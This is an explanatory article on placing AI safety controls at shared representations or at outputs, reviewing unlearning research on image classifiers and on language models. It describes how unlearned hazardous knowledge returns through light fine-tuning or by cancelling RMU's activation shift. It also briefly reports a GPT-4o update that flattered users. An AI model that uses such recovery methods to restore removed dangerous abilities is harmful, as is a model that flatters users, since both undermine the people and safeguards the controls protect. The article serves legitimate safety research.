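# Should AI safety controls target a model's shared representations or its outputs?

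## What is a shared representation, and where can a safety control be placed?

Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), compute an answer in two stages. The first stage turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a vector, which is the network's *representation* of the input. The second stage computes the answer from that vector. Learning a good representation takes a lot of data and computing power, so developers tend to train one and reuse it in search engines, classifiers and new models that start from the original.

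Safety controls are measures against harmful results, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon, a database revealing private facts, or a hiring tool treating some applicants worse than others. A developer can apply a control to the shared representation or to particular systems that use it. A control on one system leaves the others unchanged, while a control on the representation can extend both its protection and any damage it does to all of them.

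### Encoder and head

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write an image classifier as

f(x) = Wφ(x) + b.

The function φ is the *encoder*, which consists of every layer of the network except the last. It turns the picture x into the vector φ(x). The matrix W and the vector b make up the *head*. W has one row for each class. The score for class k is the dot product of row w_k with φ(x), plus the bias b_k, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

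Because the head is a single linear step, anyone who can run the encoder can train another head with little compute. Researchers use this to measure representations by freezing the encoder, training a new linear classifier on its vectors, and testing how accurately the classifier predicts some property of the input. This classifier is called a *linear probe*. Its accuracy shows how much information about that property a linear classifier can extract from the representation, regardless of how the original head used it.

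A language model has the same two parts. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its own contribution: h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + block_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}), in the notation of *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026). After the last layer comes the head, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

P(next token) = softmax(W·h + b).

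Here W has a row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With a two-output head instead, the same layers can sort spam from ordinary mail.

"Representation" refers to the vectors at every layer, as it does in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026). These vectors all have the same length, so researchers can apply the final head to a middle layer and see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. This technique is called the logit lens. Where the encoder ends is therefore partly a matter of choice. A developer who removes information from the last layer may leave it intact in an earlier one.

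### How one representation comes to serve many uses

The simplest way to reuse an encoder is to add heads. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter image encoder without human labels, froze it, and used it for different tasks. It reached state-of-the-art results in finding objects in a picture (a mean average precision of 66.1 on the COCO benchmark) and in labelling a scene pixel by pixel (63.0 on ADE20k). A device that needs several such outputs has to run the encoder only once per picture.

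Representations are also used outside the model. An *embedding* is a representation that someone has extracted from a model and stored or shared. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes how search engines, recommendation systems, and chatbots that look up documents before answering routinely store embeddings of text in a database. Hospitals can also share embeddings of medical images. Anyone who has the embeddings can use them without the model's original head, because any program that takes them as input can serve as a new head.

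*Fine-tuning* is the further training of an existing model on new data. Outsiders can do this freely when a model has *open weights*, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines as parameters that are publicly available for download. Developers cannot recall weights once they have published them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, learned from outside testers that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

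The spread of a single base model is easiest to see on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models there and traces 146 derivatives back to one language model from IBM. New work also clusters around a few suppliers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that by February 2026, 69% of new fine-tuned versions and other adaptations started from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, up from 1% two years earlier. That figure somewhat overstates how many adaptations share a representation, because Qwen includes many different models, with 66 in its third generation alone.

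### Where a control can act

Developers can place controls at any point from the training data to the finished answer. Before training, they can remove hazardous material from the data, which is known as data filtering. Tse and colleagues count this among the most durable defences for open-weight models, arguing that nobody can reactivate an ability the model never acquired. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

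After training, the developer can change the representation itself. *Unlearning* is an attempt to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. *Concept erasure* transforms the vectors so that a chosen attribute, such as a person's sex, can no longer be predicted from them. Some unlearning methods mostly disturb the head, however, so a method's name does not establish where it acts.

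Controls can also be placed further along, at the head or in the model's trained behaviour. In preference training, chatbot developers collect human ratings of answers and train the model to give highly rated ones, including refusals of dangerous requests. This training usually changes weights throughout the network, so the representations shift as well. It still counts as an output-level control because the training signal depends only on the text the model produces. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) makes the same distinction, grouping preference training with programs that monitor text and contrasting both with methods that read or modify internal states.

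The last place to put a control is outside the model, in filters that check incoming prompts and outgoing answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates these filters very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. A user who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the filters out.

A control aimed at the representation can do three different things to it, and evidence about one says little about the others.

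- It can *change* the representation, as unlearning and concept erasure try to do. The alteration then travels with the weights or the embeddings to whoever receives them.
- It can *read or steer* the representation while the model runs. A probe watches the internal vectors for signs of a harmful answer; steering adds something to the vectors to push the answer another way. The weights stay as they were, so the protection lasts only as long as the operator keeps the extra machinery switched on.
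- It can *restrict access*. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, or the owner of a database limits who may fetch the embeddings, and the contents of the representation remain untouched.

Access restrictions can be temporary. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote Tse and colleagues' framework, released its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026 first to vetted security partners, then more widely through a hosted service, and finally as downloadable weights. Once the weights could be downloaded, the model's safety depended on what they contained.

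### A toy example

Suppose an encoder maps every picture of class A to the point (1, 0), every picture of class B to (0, 1) and every picture of class C to (−1, −1). The head uses these three points as the rows of W, and every bias starts at zero. Each picture then scores highest for its own class. Now the developer wants the classifier to forget A, and sets A's bias to −10.

| Picture | Point | Scores for A, B, C at first | Scores for A, B, C after the change |
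|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, −1: answer A | −9, 0, −1: answer B |
| B | (0, 1) | 0, 1, −1: answer B | −10, 1, −1: answer B |
| C | (−1, −1) | −1, −1, 2: answer C | −11, −1, 2: answer C |

The encoder still puts A at (1, 0), away from the other two classes, even though the classifier's answers suggest that it can no longer recognize A but has lost nothing else. Setting the bias back to zero restores the old classifier, and someone who never saw the old head could fit a new one from a single labelled picture of each class. Gao and colleagues found much the same pattern in real image classifiers.

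The developer could instead retrain the encoder to map pictures of A to (0, 1), the same point as B. A head receives only the point and always gives the same answer for the same point, so no head, linear or not, could then distinguish A from B. If the two classes are equally common, a head can classify them with at most 50% accuracy.

The merger can break tools that other teams have built on the encoder. Suppose a second team built a tool that separates B from everything else, which a head could do by checking whether the second coordinate is above one half. After the merger, their tool must get either all of the As or all of the Bs wrong, which is a third of all pictures if the three classes are equally common. A third team that only wants to pick out C is unaffected. The harm from an erasure depends on whether anyone else needed the distinction it removed, and the developer of a widely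 shared encoder has no list of those people.

Real encoders map the pictures of a class to points spread over a region. A developer may make the averages of two classes, A and B, coincide while the individual points remain distinguishable. A linear head then fails to separate the classes, but a more flexible one may succeed. The pictures themselves also still differ, so someone with the encoder's weights can train it to separate A and B again.

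### The case for each side

Those who favor controls on the representation argue that adapted models inherit properties from the model they are built on. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They warned that adapted models inherit the original's defects, and expected improvements to spread in the same way. Output-level controls have to be rebuilt for each system by developers whose skill and care vary widely, and anyone with the weights can discard them. Tse and colleagues add that when a large share of applications depends on a few open models, one unresolved flaw can make many of them fail together. However, a repair to the base model reaches only systems built or rebuilt on the repaired version, and when the weights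 are open, downstream developers may choose not to adopt it.

Those who prefer to act on outputs point out that harm depends on use. An account of the weaknesses in a country's defences against biological attack can help a student, a health ministry or an attacker, and no edit to the representation can withhold it from the attacker while keeping it available to the other two. Bommasani and colleagues concede that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about a foundation model that people may adapt in unforeseen ways. A company can test its filter on the requests it receives and replace the filter when it fails, without affecting anyone else's product. Guan and colleagues also found, in a side-by-side comparison, that training on outputs gave stronger overall control than steering did. These arguments all assume that the operator wants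 the control to work, which is a fair assumption for a hosted chatbot but not for a model downloaded by someone who wants the dangerous answer.

### Three tests

Much of the dispute, then, is about who holds what, and three tests make it possible to compare controls on that footing.

Gao and colleagues use a linear probe to test whether a control survives a new head. They freeze the encoder, train a new linear classifier on all the data, including the classes the model was supposed to forget, and measure its accuracy on those classes. A high score means little without comparison to an encoder that never saw the forgotten class, since features learned from other pictures may separate that class anyway. A low score shows only that a linear classifier can't recover the class, and a nonlinear one still might. The test matters wherever outsiders have the embeddings or weights. It doesn't apply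 to customers who receive only text from a hosted model, because they have no vectors to attach a head to.

*Does the control survive fine-tuning?* Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and training, so a yes or no answer is of little use. Researchers can instead report how many examples, how many training steps and how much computing power it takes to undo them. They need to test harmless data as well as hostile data, because fine-tuning on ordinary data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Tse and colleagues note that customers can also override safety training when a company hosts the model but sells fine-tuning as a service.

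A safety control can also harm other uses of the model. Developers usually check for this with a *retain set*, the data on which the model must keep performing. In the toy example, the merged encoder passes this check because it still gets every B and every C right, yet the second team's tool is broken. The check therefore has to include tasks that the control's designer did not have in mind. It is hardest to pass when the unwanted and useful information go together, because erasing a sensitive attribute can then remove part of what a permitted task relies on (He, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Erasing the Wrong Thing*). Output-level controls also have drawbacks, mainly the refusal of harmless requests, but when the control is a filter on one product, those drawbacks affect only that product.

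## Does a classifier that stops naming a class still recognise it?

Developers usually judge unlearning by two accuracies. Accuracy on the *forget set*, the data whose influence they want to remove, should fall to zero, while accuracy on the retain set should stay the same. Gao and colleagues asked whether a classifier that meets both targets has lost the forgotten class or only stopped naming it. They removed whole classes of pictures, such as every airplane, because labels make it easy to measure how much a new head can recover.

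The researchers trained ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, on three collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). They then applied six unlearning methods. Some runs removed one class, while others removed three from CIFAR-10, ten from CIFAR-100 or twenty from Tiny-ImageNet. For comparison, they trained other networks from scratch without the forgotten classes. They then tested every encoder with a linear probe. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten classes in per cent, averaged over five to ten choices of class.

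| Model | What the developer does | CIFAR-10, 1 class: output | CIFAR-10, 1 class: probe | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Trains on everything | 93.98 | 94.02 | 66.08 |
| Retrained | Trains from scratch on the retain set | 0.00 | 77.35 | 30.36 |
| Random Label | Trains on forget pictures with random wrong labels | 0.00 | 92.49 | 57.82 |
| SalUn | Does the same, but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set | 0.00 | 92.57 | 56.52 |
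| UNSIR | Damages the class with specially made noise, then repairs the rest | 0.48 | 85.29 | 61.10 |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy to match the original on retained pictures and differ on forgotten ones | 0.00 | 74.79 | 56.90 |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set | 0.00 | 67.09 | 54.68 |
| SVD | Suppresses activation patterns typical of the class, without training | 0.00 | 61.80 | 63.64 |

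On CIFAR-10, SalUn stopped the classifier from ever predicting the forgotten class, but a probe on the same encoder still identified 92.57% of that class's test pictures. A simpler check, which assigns each picture to the class with the nearest average vector, identified 93.70%. The classifier's accuracy on the other nine classes fell by less than a percentage point, to 93.19%, so SalUn looks successful by the usual measures. With Random Label, output accuracy on the forgotten class dropped to zero within the first few training steps, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout training.

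### How the head alone can hide a class

The explanation rests on *neural collapse*, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. When training continues after a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, the vectors of each class cluster around their average. The averages spread out until they are all equally far apart, and each row of the head comes to point at the average of its own class, measured from the common centre of the averages. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages, measured from that centre, is −1/(K−1). Three classes are therefore 120 degrees apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.

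Suppose that unlearning changes the head but leaves these averages, written μ, in place. Gao and colleagues prove that a method of the NegGrad type then produces the rows

w_k = −(1−γ)μ_k for the forgotten class k, and w_i ∝ αμ_i + βμ_k for each retained class i,

where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's row now points directly away from its own pictures, and the other rows lean slightly towards them. The name for this is *feature-classifier misalignment*.

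Suppose a developer makes a classifier with three classes, A, B and C, forget A without changing its representations of the pictures, using γ = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. A picture of A then scores −0.5 for A and −0.35 for both B and C, so the classifier never labels it A. A picture of B scores 0.25 for A, 0.85 for B and −0.5 for C, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

Real networks collapse only approximately, but the measurements fit. After unlearning, the rows for retained classes still pointed at their class averages, while the forgotten class's row had turned away from its own. Gao and colleagues also froze the encoder and let each unlearning method change only the head. When the methods had to forget one CIFAR-10 class, all six cut output accuracy on it to 0.01% or less and kept slightly more accuracy on the other classes than when they could change the whole network. Forgetting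 was less complete with ten CIFAR-100 classes, where head-only SalUn still correctly labelled 4.18% of the forgotten pictures and head-only SVD about half.

*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) also tests an even blunter method, which sets the forgotten class's score to minus infinity at inference and changes no weights. On CIFAR-10, a small network with this filter had 90.90% accuracy on the retained classes and 0% on the forgotten one. A network retrained without the forgotten class had 90.70% and 0%. These two accuracies, the usual measures of unlearning, therefore can't distinguish a filtered model from one that never saw the data.

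None of this proves that the ordinary versions of these methods leave the encoder unchanged. NegGrad+ cut the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 27 points, so it must have changed the representation substantially.

### What a model that never saw the class can do

A linear probe is trained on labelled pictures of the forgotten class, so some of its accuracy may come from new learning. The networks retrained without that class give a rough estimate of how much. On CIFAR-10, a probe using their features identified 77.35% of the class's test pictures. The probe reached 92.57% with SalUn, so only about 15 points plausibly remain from the original training on the class. That is still most of the 17-point gap between the retrained and original networks.

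The single-class results on CIFAR-100 are stranger, because the probe reached 85.2% on the networks retrained without the class and only 75% on the originals, which had trained on it. These averages come from five classes with 100 test pictures each, so chance may explain some of the difference. But the probe also scored lower on the networks from all six unlearning methods than on the retrained ones, so it would be hard to argue from these results that any of the methods had left information about the class in the network.

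On CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ and SVD fell clearly below the retrained baseline when they removed one class. SCRUB also fell below it, but by less than the usual variation between classes. The advantage disappeared when three classes were removed, with NegGrad+ at 73.91% and the baseline at 67.33%.

Removing many classes at once gives the best evidence that knowledge survives. When twenty Tiny-ImageNet classes were removed, the probe's accuracy on them was only 30.36% for the retrained networks, presumably because the remaining classes supplied fewer useful features. It was 55% to 61% for the five methods that had largely stopped the classifier from naming those classes. (SVD is excluded because the classifier still named them with 59% accuracy.) General-purpose features can't account for a gap that large.

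The baseline also depends on where the encoder came from. Gao and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, another type of image network, that had already trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset. Their "retrained" model was the same network fine-tuned without the forgotten CIFAR-10 class. A probe on it scored 97.71%, against 98.17% for the original, which left little room for unlearning to show an effect. Developers who adapt a widely shared encoder usually have the same problem, because they can repeat their own fine-tuning but not the earlier training.

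Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, object that a probe trained on labelled examples may create a new region for the class instead of finding an old one. To try to avoid this, their audit retrains the model's head on random vectors instead of pictures. It runs the vectors through the unlearned model's head and keeps those that the head classifies most and least confidently. The most confident ones keep the labels the head gave them. The least confident ones, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, get the label of the forgotten class. The auditor retrains the head on these vectors, then tests it on real pictures.

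This treatment recovered the forgotten class after several unlearning methods, so the head's new boundary cannot have come from labelled examples. Even here, though, only some of those methods left the class easier to recover than it was from a matching model retrained without it. An attacker with the weights may therefore not need any examples of the class, and may have some success even against a model that never trained on it.

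### What should count as forgotten?

Someone who wants their data deleted is asking for its influence to be undone, so the natural standard is a model retrained without that data. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) applies this standard by scoring a probe relative to the retrained baseline.

However, a probe captures only one of the ways a representation can differ from a retrained model's. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten models without the forgotten class, to see how much retrained models vary, and compared representations using a similarity score called CKA. The score is 1 when two encoders arrange the same pictures in the same pattern, even if one pattern is rotated or resized. On forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures, a separate retrained model averaged 0.800 against the ten, the original model 0.580, SCRUB 0.517, and a method called Amnesiac 0.087. By this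 measure, SCRUB and Amnesiac left the representation less like a retrained model's than the original was, though both had zero output accuracy on the class.

For a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability, matching the retrained model may not be enough. If the task were to stop people from building an airplane detector, an encoder that supports one with 77% accuracy would be a poor result, however it was trained. The sensible measure is the highest accuracy anyone can get using the encoder, and the target should be lower than the retrained model's accuracy. The same difficulty arises for language models trained on filtered data.

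*Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) reports that, after its edit, a new linear probe scored about 10% on the forgotten class in CIFAR-10 and 1% in CIFAR-100, roughly what guessing would achieve. A linear probe can't rule out recovery by a nonlinear head or by retraining the encoder, so this result doesn't establish the paper's claim that the loss is irreversible.

Going below the baseline can also harm uses that the retain set doesn't cover, because the encoder may get worse at whatever resembles the forgotten class. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) tests forgetting on classes that resemble those of a later task. The resemblance was meant to make the test harder, but it is also a problem for people who need the later task. For an encoder with many users, promising that it will behave as if it had never seen the data is more modest, and probably safer, than promising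 that nobody can use it to recognise the class. Keeping the second promise would require much more of the developer and take more away from everyone else.

### Taking the class out of the encoder

Gao and colleagues propose to stop the head's rows from rotating away from the vectors of their classes. Before each pass through the data, the developer computes the average vector of every class, subtracts the overall average, scales the results to length one, and uses them as the rows of the head. This *class-mean-features* head stays frozen while an ordinary unlearning method updates the encoder, and the developer rebuilds the head after the pass. Because each row points toward its own class's average, the method can lower a class's score only by moving the pictures' vectors.

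This worked well with UNSIR. On CIFAR-10, the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 85.29% to 31.16%, and retained accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary UNSIR. With SalUn, the probe's accuracy only fell from 92.57% to 84.68%, and the classifier now named the forgotten class 78% of the time. NegGrad+ did not improve under the probe. Gao and colleagues write that the class-mean versions consistently score below the retrained baseline, but their CIFAR-10 figures for SalUn and Random Label are above it. The new head does at least make failure easier to notice, because a class the encoder still represents is more likely to appear in the classifier's answers.

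The method of Hatami and colleagues edits the weights directly, without further training. They divide the network into five stages and, at each one, compute the average vector for every class. They then subtract from the forgotten class's average whatever a combination of the retained averages can reproduce. The remainder, scaled to length one, is a direction q specific to the forgotten class, and the edit makes the next layer less sensitive to it:

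W′ = W(I − αqqᵀ).

At α = 1, the layer no longer responds to the direction. The method sets α = (2a − 1) × ℓ/5, where ℓ is the stage number and a is a probe's accuracy at separating forgotten from retained pictures at that stage. At stage three, with a probe accuracy of 90%, α is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the edit removes about half of the layer's sensitivity to the direction. Early stages get a lighter edit because they detect edges and textures that all classes share.

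Hatami and colleagues say this rule has no settings to tune, yet they raised α by hand in some experiments. For a transformer on Tiny-ImageNet they added 3 to every value, which makes the formula reverse and enlarge the direction instead of removing it. The method also assumes that an average describes a class well, which is doubtful for a class that contains several different kinds of picture. However, when they removed CIFAR-10 classes one after another, depth-aware removal kept accuracy on the forgotten classes at or near zero through nine rounds, whereas SalUn's second removal brought the first class back almost completely.

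*POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the geometry of neural collapse, in which four collapsed classes form a tetrahedron. Projecting the tetrahedron along the line through its centre and the forgotten class's corner places the other three corners on an equilateral triangle, the ideal arrangement for three classes. The same holds for any number of classes. The simpler version, POUR-P, applies this projection to the vectors after they leave the encoder. POUR-D trains the encoder to produce the projected vectors, using only images from the forget set.

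Le and colleagues prove that, under ideal collapse, all forgotten pictures land on the origin, where the head gives every retained class the same probability. They call this complete forgetting, but the pictures are as easy to find at the origin as they were in their old position, and a new head can recognise them. The new head gives the forgotten class a row of zeros and a small positive bias. At the origin all the other scores are zero, so the forgotten class scores highest. At the corners of the triangle, the correct retained class still scores higher.

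The measurements for POUR-D are also mixed. In an independent test on forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures, Yong and colleagues found that its similarity to retrained models was 0.630, better than the 0.580 of the original model before unlearning but well short of 0.800. On CIFAR-100, Le and colleagues report a score that combines closeness to a retrained model on forgotten and retained pictures. POUR-D scored 0.65, and the original model scored 0.68.

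*Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a small extra layer f between it and the head. The training objective has two parts. The first penalizes the squared distance between a retained picture's vector z and f(z), so that f changes these vectors little. The second penalizes the squared distance between f(z) for a forgotten picture and the vectors of pictures drawn from the whole dataset, which pulls forgotten pictures towards the overall average to remove whatever identifies them. A developer without access to the retained data can use the rows of the original head instead, since under neural collapse each row points towards its class's average.

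The next table shows how these remedies affected accuracy, in per cent. Accuracy on the retained classes sometimes rises because the classifier has one fewer wrong answer to choose from.

| Remedy | Test | Retained classes, before and after | Forgotten classes at the output, after | Encoder changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSIR with class-mean head | CIFAR-10, 1 class | 93.98 → 91.79 | 12.91 | Yes |
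| Depth-aware removal, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 1 class | 84.80 → 86.20 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Depth-aware removal, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 classes | 53.34 → 52.12 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Depth-aware removal, small network | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 classes | 54.78 → 34.68 | 0.00 | Yes |
| POUR-P | CIFAR-100, 1 class | 77.69 → 77.65 | 0.00 | No |
| POUR-D | CIFAR-100, 1 class | 77.69 → 73.44 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Representation Unlearning | CIFAR-100, 5 classes | 73.8 → 73.4 | 0.2 | No |
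| Representation Unlearning | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 classes | 59.7 → 58.7 | 0.6 | No |
| Representation Unlearning, no retained data | Tiny-ImageNet, 10 classes | 59.7 → 51.6 | 0.5 | No |

The two POUR rows are the most useful comparison, because both versions aim at the same projection. Applying it after the encoder barely reduced accuracy on the retained classes, while training it into the encoder reduced that accuracy by about four points. Depth-aware removal shows that editing the encoder can cause little loss, but the loss varies a lot with the network. The same ten-class removal lowered accuracy by about one point in a ResNet and twenty in a smaller network.

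Whether adding a layer is good enough depends on what outsiders can access. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that the raw representation still encodes the forget set, and that their method protects a model only when users reach it through an interface. A company that hosts the model and releases nothing upstream of the extra layer can rely on this method, which adds about a microsecond of processing per picture. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can delete the layer and recover the original encoder.

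## Why does removed knowledge return in language models, and does a deeper edit help?

Many of the image classifiers in the last section still represented a class after they stopped naming it, and a linear probe was enough to detect it. Surviving knowledge can be harder to detect in language models, because some unlearning methods disturb the representation so much that a probe finds almost nothing. The knowledge still comes back after fine-tuning on ten harmless examples.

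### Scrambling hazardous text

Researchers usually measure dangerous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, because publishing the dangerous information itself would defeat the purpose. A model that scores near 25%, the score expected from guessing, probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that a model could combine what it knows to help with an attack.

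The same work introduced an early way to unlearn by acting on hidden states, another name for a language model's representations at each layer. The method became known as RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. It fine-tunes a few of the model's lower layers on hazardous texts (the forget set) and ordinary ones (the retain set), and minimises

L = E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²,

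averaged over the tokens t of each text. Here h(t) is the hidden state at one chosen layer, h₀(t) is the original model's hidden state for the same token, u is a fixed random direction and c sets how far to push. The first term drags hazardous text towards the meaningless point c·u, whatever the text was about. The second holds ordinary text where it was, and α sets the balance between the two. The layers above then receive noise whenever the topic is hazardous, and the model produces gibberish.

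Li and colleagues report results for a related method called CUT, which uses a calculated direction instead of a random one. They subtract the model's hidden state for "You are an expert at" a topic from its hidden state for "You are a novice at" the same topic. On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Linear probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, so the knowledge seemed to stay removed even with a newly trained output head.

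The MMLU average dropped only slightly, but scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the removed knowledge. That loss would affect legitimate users in those fields. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent relearning once the weights are public. They meant it mainly for hosted models.

### Ten harmless examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared RMU with two methods whose training signal comes from the model's answers. They used DPO, a common form of preference training, to train Zephyr-7B to prefer refusals to correct answers on hazardous topics. NPO lowered the probability of the hazardous answers directly, with an extra term to protect the retain set. They then fine-tuned each model on a few examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

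| Test | Unprotected | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, before fine-tuning | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| WMDP biology, after 10 retain-set examples | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| WMDP biology, after 5 forget-set examples | – | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| MMLU, before fine-tuning | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

The second row shows most clearly that the knowledge must still have been in the weights, because ten passages of general biology can't teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions about something else. The most knowledge returned after RMU, the only one of the three methods that targets hidden states, though the comparison isn't quite even because the examples for NPO and DPO were multiple-choice questions and those for RMU were plain text. The least returned after NPO, but NPO also lowered the MMLU score by six points.

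RMU is easy to reverse partly because of how it works. Łucki and colleagues found that once a hazardous keyword appears, the edited layers distort the hidden states of all later tokens. The knowledge in the other layers stays intact, so fine-tuning only has to stop the distortion. The researchers brought accuracy back to 64.7% without changing any weights, by cancelling the shift that RMU had introduced. RMU had also reduced the accuracy of probes on the middle layers to near chance. A probe can't read an answer that the network is prevented from computing, so its failure is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

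*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists relearning from small amounts of unrelated data as a general weakness of unlearning methods. It adds that more robust methods are less efficient, less stable or worse at harmless tasks. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys work up to the middle of 2026 and distinguishes suppressing a behaviour, weakening the representation behind it, and true forgetting, which means matching a retrained model. None of the method families it reviewed achieved true forgetting.

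### Why the same directions are costly to edit and easy to restore

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, offer an explanation that starts from how training changes a layer. When a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, an update computed from a text has the form

ΔW = Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ,

where a_t is the vector entering the layer at token t, and g_t says how the layer's output should change there. For any other input x, the update shifts the output by ΔW·x = Σ_t g_t (a_t · x). An edit learned from one text therefore affects another text to the extent that their vectors overlap.

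Updates for forgetting different facts can overlap heavily. In a small Llama model, the update for forgetting that Paris is the capital of France was 84% similar to the update for a fact about another capital, but only 7% to 10% similar to updates for facts like "water contains hydrogen". It was about 50% similar to the updates for German and Spanish translations of the Paris sentence, and only weakly similar to those for Russian and Portuguese translations. An unfiltered edit could therefore damage a neighbouring fact more than the same fact in another language.

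Sondej and colleagues use principal component analysis to find the overlapping directions. They collect the vectors that enter a layer while the model reads the forget set. The first principal component is the direction in which these vectors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. For the biology forget set, the top components correspond to words that harmless biology articles also use, such as "virus", "outbreaks", "the" and "in". Components far down the list respond to details of particular experiments.

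Sondej and colleagues report that in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the top 50 components account for 36.4% of the variance of the retain set. This is probably a share of the variance in the 400 components they analysed, because a more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives the top 100 only about 14% of the total. Within the analysed components, four existing unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of their update in the top 50, an attacker who fine-tunes on hazardous text puts 34% there, and RepSelect puts about 6% there. An evenly spread update would put 12.5% there if this analysis also covered 400 components. The comparison leaves out RMU because it edits too few layers to compare layer by layer.

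The attacker's share explains why knowledge returns so quickly. Fine-tuning on text from the same field builds its updates out of similar vectors, so they mostly fall along the same top components and overwrite whatever an earlier edit did there. Sondej and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Suppose an edit avoids the top k directions completely, and the attacker's update is proportional to the original forget-set gradient, whose singular values (its strengths along successive directions) are σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The share of the attacker's update, measured by squared size, that can touch the edit is then

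ε_k = Σ_{i>k} σ_i² / Σ_i σ_i².

If four directions have strengths 10, 5, 2 and 1, and the edit avoids the first two, the share is (2² + 1²)/(10² + 5² + 2² + 1²) = 5/130, or 3.8%. The proof covers only attackers whose data resemble the forget set in this way.

Sondej and colleagues call the lower components "forget-specific", but their measurements only partly support this. The top ten components carry 19.3% of the variance in hazardous text (the forget set) and 4.5% in harmless text (the retain set), a ratio of 4.3. For components 300 to 400 the ratio is 1.4, so the top components are more characteristic of hazardous text. But each of the lower components carries about 0.04% of the variance in harmless text, compared with 0.45% for each of the top ten. A developer can therefore change the lower components with little effect on how the model processes harmless text, even if they aren't specific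 to hazardous text.

### Damping the shared directions

RepSelect (representation selectivity) filters an ordinary unlearning update before applying it to the weights. The developer first trains a small add-on to the model for one pass over the forget set, to bring out behaviour that the model normally suppresses. With the add-on active, the developer computes the update that would raise the model's error on each forget-set example, and sums these updates without applying them. A singular value decomposition of this sum gives its strongest directions v_i and their strengths λ_i. These directions approximate the principal components of the hidden vectors and take less compute to find. The top 50 of each overlap by 65%.

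The filter then replaces each vector a by

a′ = a − Σ_{i=1}^k (1 − λ_min/λ_i) ⟨a, v_i⟩ v_i,

where k is 512 by default and λ_min is the smallest of the k strengths. In effect, it multiplies the part of a along v_i by λ_min/λ_i. Suppose three directions have strengths 10, 2 and 1, and a vector has the components 5, 4 and 3 along them. After damping, the components are 0.5, 2 and 3. The largest has become the smallest, and anything outside the top k stays unchanged. RepSelect damps the output side of the update in the same way, then discards the add-on and changes the weights in a single step, W ← W − αΔW′.

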